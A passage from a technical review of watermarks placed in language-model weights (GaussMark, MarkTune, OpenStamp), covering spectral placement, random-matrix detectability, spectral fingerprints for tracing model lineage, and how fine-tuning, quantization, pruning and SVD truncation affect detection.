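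Block and colleagues reported essentially no loss of quality. Llama 3.1 8B solved 61.1% of GSM8K problems with the mark and 63.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error. But they chose the layer, matrix and noise strength after checking candidates on the same benchmarks, and kept only settings that did no significant harm. The result shows that harmless settings exist for these tests, but it is weaker evidence about abilities the tests do not cover. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts GaussMark to models that generate text by gradual refinement, where a different watermark gave a better balance between detection and quality.

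The noise is also large relative to the weights it marks. Zhao and colleagues tuned GaussMark for detectability with little loss of quality, and the key had about the same norm as the marked matrix in Qwen3 and 1.2 times its norm in Llama 2. Quality fell little because the key changes only one matrix, in layer 28 or 30, and leaves more than 200 others intact.

### Room outside the leading directions

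Any change to an n × n matrix is a sum of terms αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with n² free coefficients. If a mark must avoid the top 10% of input directions and the top 10% of output directions, a restriction like the one REVIVE places on factual edits, it can still use 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the coefficients. For n = 4,096, that is about 13.6 million out of 16.8 million. A mark confined to the smallest tenth on both sides can use 1%, or about 168,000. These counts are large because a mark can connect any permitted input direction to any permitted output direction. If it could only resize the existing components outside the top 10%, it would have fewer than 3,700 coefficients.

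This count measures how many coefficients are available for a key, not how strong the key's signal is in the text. The gradient tends to be large along directions where the inputs are strong, and these are often the leading input directions. The excluded 19% of the coefficients can therefore hold much more than 19% of the squared gradient.

Block and colleagues tested a "rank-reduced" version of GaussMark that adds noise only outside the leading components and projects the gradient in the same way before computing ψ. They cite Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that the lower components act as noise. The table shows the average loss per token on web text.

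| Model | Leading components left unmarked | Unmarked | Ordinary GaussMark | Rank-reduced GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 of 4,096 | 1.920 | 1.939 | 1.941 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 512 of 4,096 | 2.171 | 2.233 | 2.190 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1,024 of 3,072 | 2.140 | 2.162 | 2.162 |

Rank reduction lessened the watermark's harm to model quality only in Llama. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the key's position in the spectrum, because the rank-reduced key was also in a different layer and a different type of matrix, and had a third of the variance. The two versions also had similar results on GSM8K and on AlpacaEval, where a stronger model compares two answers to the same request. The marked region includes the whole middle of the spectrum as well as the bottom, so these results do not show the effect of marking only the smallest components.

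Block and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on one down-projection matrix in Phi-3.5-mini. As they excluded more leading components, the model tolerated more noise before its GSM8K score fell. In their wider tests, however, excluding more components also made the watermark harder to detect. Both effects follow from the approximation above. Excluding leading components makes the projected gradient smaller, so a unit of noise changes the text less and leaves less signal in it. For small keys, the KL divergence needed for a given average ψ is the same wherever the key is placed. Avoiding the leading components can still help if the resulting changes to the text matter less to readers, but the published benchmarks show no consistent advantage.

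The rank-reduced version was also less robust when Block and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the marked text. They do not know whether rank reduction itself or the particular settings caused this. When they tried marking the unembedding, where small changes can have large effects on predictions, the mark was either almost undetectable or too harmful to the model.

### Seeing a mark in the weights

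Anyone who has both the original and the marked weights can find the key by subtracting one from the other, so secrecy depends on keeping the original private. An observer who has only the marked weights has to separate the mark from the rest of the matrix, and random matrix theory describes when this is possible.

Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, study how to recover gradients after noise has been added to them during training to protect personal data. They state that if the noise in every entry of an m × n matrix has standard deviation s, a component must be larger than s(mn)^(1/4) to produce an outlier. Below this threshold, the component's direction is lost too, because no singular vector of the noisy matrix points along it. Above the threshold, the observed direction is partly right.

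With m = n = 4,096 and s = 0.001, the threshold is 0.064, and the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge of the noise is about 0.128. For a square matrix with threshold t, a component whose true size λ is above t appears with size λ + t²/λ, and the squared cosine between its true and observed directions is 1 − t²/λ².

| True size | Observed size | Squared cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None above the noise edge of 0.128 | 0 |
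| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 0.996 |

The owner of a model can use this threshold to hide a small mark in a weight matrix. Suppose the bulk of the matrix behaves like noise with s = 0.001, and the owner adds one component of size 0.05 with secret directions u and v. An observer who computes the SVD cannot detect the component, but the owner can by computing uᵀWv. The noise adds only a random number with a standard deviation of 0.001 to this value, so the mark stands out by 50 standard deviations.

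The threshold applies less exactly to real weight matrices. It is derived for a few separate components in a very large matrix, whereas a trained matrix has thousands of components with closely spaced singular values. Noise well below the threshold can mix neighbouring directions. Trained matrices also contain structure that is not independent noise, and this structure could hide a mark or make it easier to notice.

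GaussMark reverses the roles, because its key is the noise and the original weights are the signal. For the marked up-projection of Llama 2, which is 4,096 by 11,008, a key with 1.2 times the matrix's norm puts the threshold at about 94% of the root-mean-square singular value. By this rough estimate, components smaller than that no longer have recognisable directions in the marked matrix. The key stays secret, but an observer might notice its presence by comparing the matrix with the same type of matrix in neighbouring layers, because independent noise of that size raises the norm by about 56%. Block and colleagues designed the method to mark text for a provider that keeps its weights private, so this matters mainly for models with public weights.

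### Spectral fingerprints

A fingerprint summarises a model's weights so that others can recognise its descendants. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, build one from the shape of each matrix's spectrum. They take the n eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values, in ascending order and compute

α = 1 + k / Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ln(λₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ / λₙ₋ₖ), with k = n/2.

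A low α means the largest eigenvalues are far above the middle of the spectrum. To compare two models, the researchers rank the layers by α for each of seven matrix types, calculate the rank correlation between the models, and average the seven results.

Using this similarity, the researchers identified the correct base model for 126 of 128 derived models. The similarity stayed at 0.97 or above for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, and at about 0.98 after they added noise as large as the weights. The fingerprint works well for tracing a model's origin because most later changes hardly affect it.

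α is a poor detector of hidden changes. Its formula uses only the upper half of the eigenvalues, so changing only components in the lower half does not alter α if they stay there. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not alter α either, nor does rotating the singular directions, although a rotation can completely change what the matrix does.

Even a strong mark in one matrix would barely change the similarity score. In a model with 32 layers, it could at most move one layer from the bottom of one ranking to the top, which would lower one of the seven correlations by 0.18 and the average by less than 0.03. The individual α values are more informative, since noise generally raised them. An observer with the original model's α values could notice that one matrix had changed, but could not tell from α what the change does or whether it was deliberate. Severe damage does lower the similarity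 score, which fell to 0.40 after the researchers set 70% of Llama 2's weights to zero.

### Fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Users of a model with public weights can accidentally weaken its watermark when they modify the model for ordinary reasons. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked Qwen3 models with LoRA on web text. Detection of MarkTune's watermark fell from 96.4% to 89.2% after 300 steps and to 73.0% after 1,500. GaussMark started with a weaker signal and retained much less of it. MarkTune's watermark also stayed detectable after 8-bit quantization, pruning and merging with another model.

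*Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested OpenStamp, a watermark that makes a low-rank change to the unembedding. Its detector compares the probabilities that the marked and original models give to a text. On 64-token texts from Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, it detected 85.6% to 94.8% after 8-bit quantization or after removing the smallest 30% of the weights. After only 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning, it detected 28.8% in one model and 11.6% in the other. Detection fell faster than in *MarkTune*, but OpenStamp is not necessarily more fragile, because the texts were shorter and the fine-tuning runs differed.

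Shekhar and colleagues also derive which changes weaken the evidence. If the mark changes the logits by d and a later modification changes them by r, the average evidence per token shifts by approximately Covₚ(d, r), the covariance under the marked model's probabilities. A modification can therefore change the logits considerably without weakening the mark if r is uncorrelated with d. It weakens the mark most when it lowers the logits of tokens that the mark raised. The predicted shift tracked the measured effect of fine-tuning in both models.

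Quantization is unlikely to erase GaussMark's key because the key is so large. If 8-bit storage spreads 255 levels over five standard deviations on either side of zero, the rounding error's norm is about 1% of the matrix's norm, while the key's norm is roughly equal to the matrix's.

### Whether truncation removes the mark

A weakness of placing a watermark in the trailing components is that truncation can remove it without harming the model if the model doesn't need those components. Truncation would harm a model that relies on them, but the watermark might too.

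Marking a trailing component can cause much less error than truncating it, because truncation deletes the component while a mark only adds to it. Suppose a trailing component has size 0.1 and a mark changes it by 0.01. On inputs along that direction, the squared output error from the mark is 1% of the error from deleting the component. Deleting a trailing component could therefore harm the model even if a small mark on it would not. GaussMark's marks are not this small at the strengths that Zhao and colleagues used. For an input along any direction of Llama 2's marked matrix, the key produces an output about 1.2 times as long as a component of root-mean-square size would, which is longer than the outputs of the trailing components themselves.

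In a variant mentioned only in a footnote, Block and colleagues first reduced the matrix to its leading components and then added a small amount of noise in place of the rest. This improved detection and scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, but the model performed "extremely poorly" on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers. The rank-reduced version, which keeps the original trailing components under the noise, won 47% to 50% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the unmarked model. The contrast suggests that the deleted components mattered for open-ended answers. But they give no scores for the footnote variant and do not report truncation without noise, so the combination of truncation and noise may have caused the damage.

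Judged by perplexity, truncating a single late MLP matrix may harm a model little more than GaussMark's watermark does. LASER's truncation of an up-projection raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data by only about 4%, and GaussMark raised the perplexity of generated text by a similar percentage, though the models, texts and ways of measuring perplexity differ. Truncating every matrix does far more harm, as the collapse of LLaMA-7B under plain SVD showed. A mark's resistance to truncation therefore depends partly on whether others can tell which matrix contains it.

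Whether the mark survives truncation also depends on its strength, because truncation ranks the components of the marked matrix, not the original. The components of a strong key can rank above some of the original leading ones, as those of large factual edits did, and part of the key then survives. Light truncation would remove little of a key spread over the whole spectrum. A truncated model can behave differently from the original whether or not the mark survives, so it needs its own evaluation.

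None of these watermarking papers tests SVD truncation of a marked matrix. A direct experiment would truncate the same matrix to several ranks in a marked and an unmarked model, and measure watermark detection, perplexity and the quality of open-ended answers at each rank. If the mark became undetectable while the answers remained good, the trailing components would be a poor place for a mark that has to last. If answer quality fell first, they would offer some protection against truncation, although fine-tuning could still weaken the mark.
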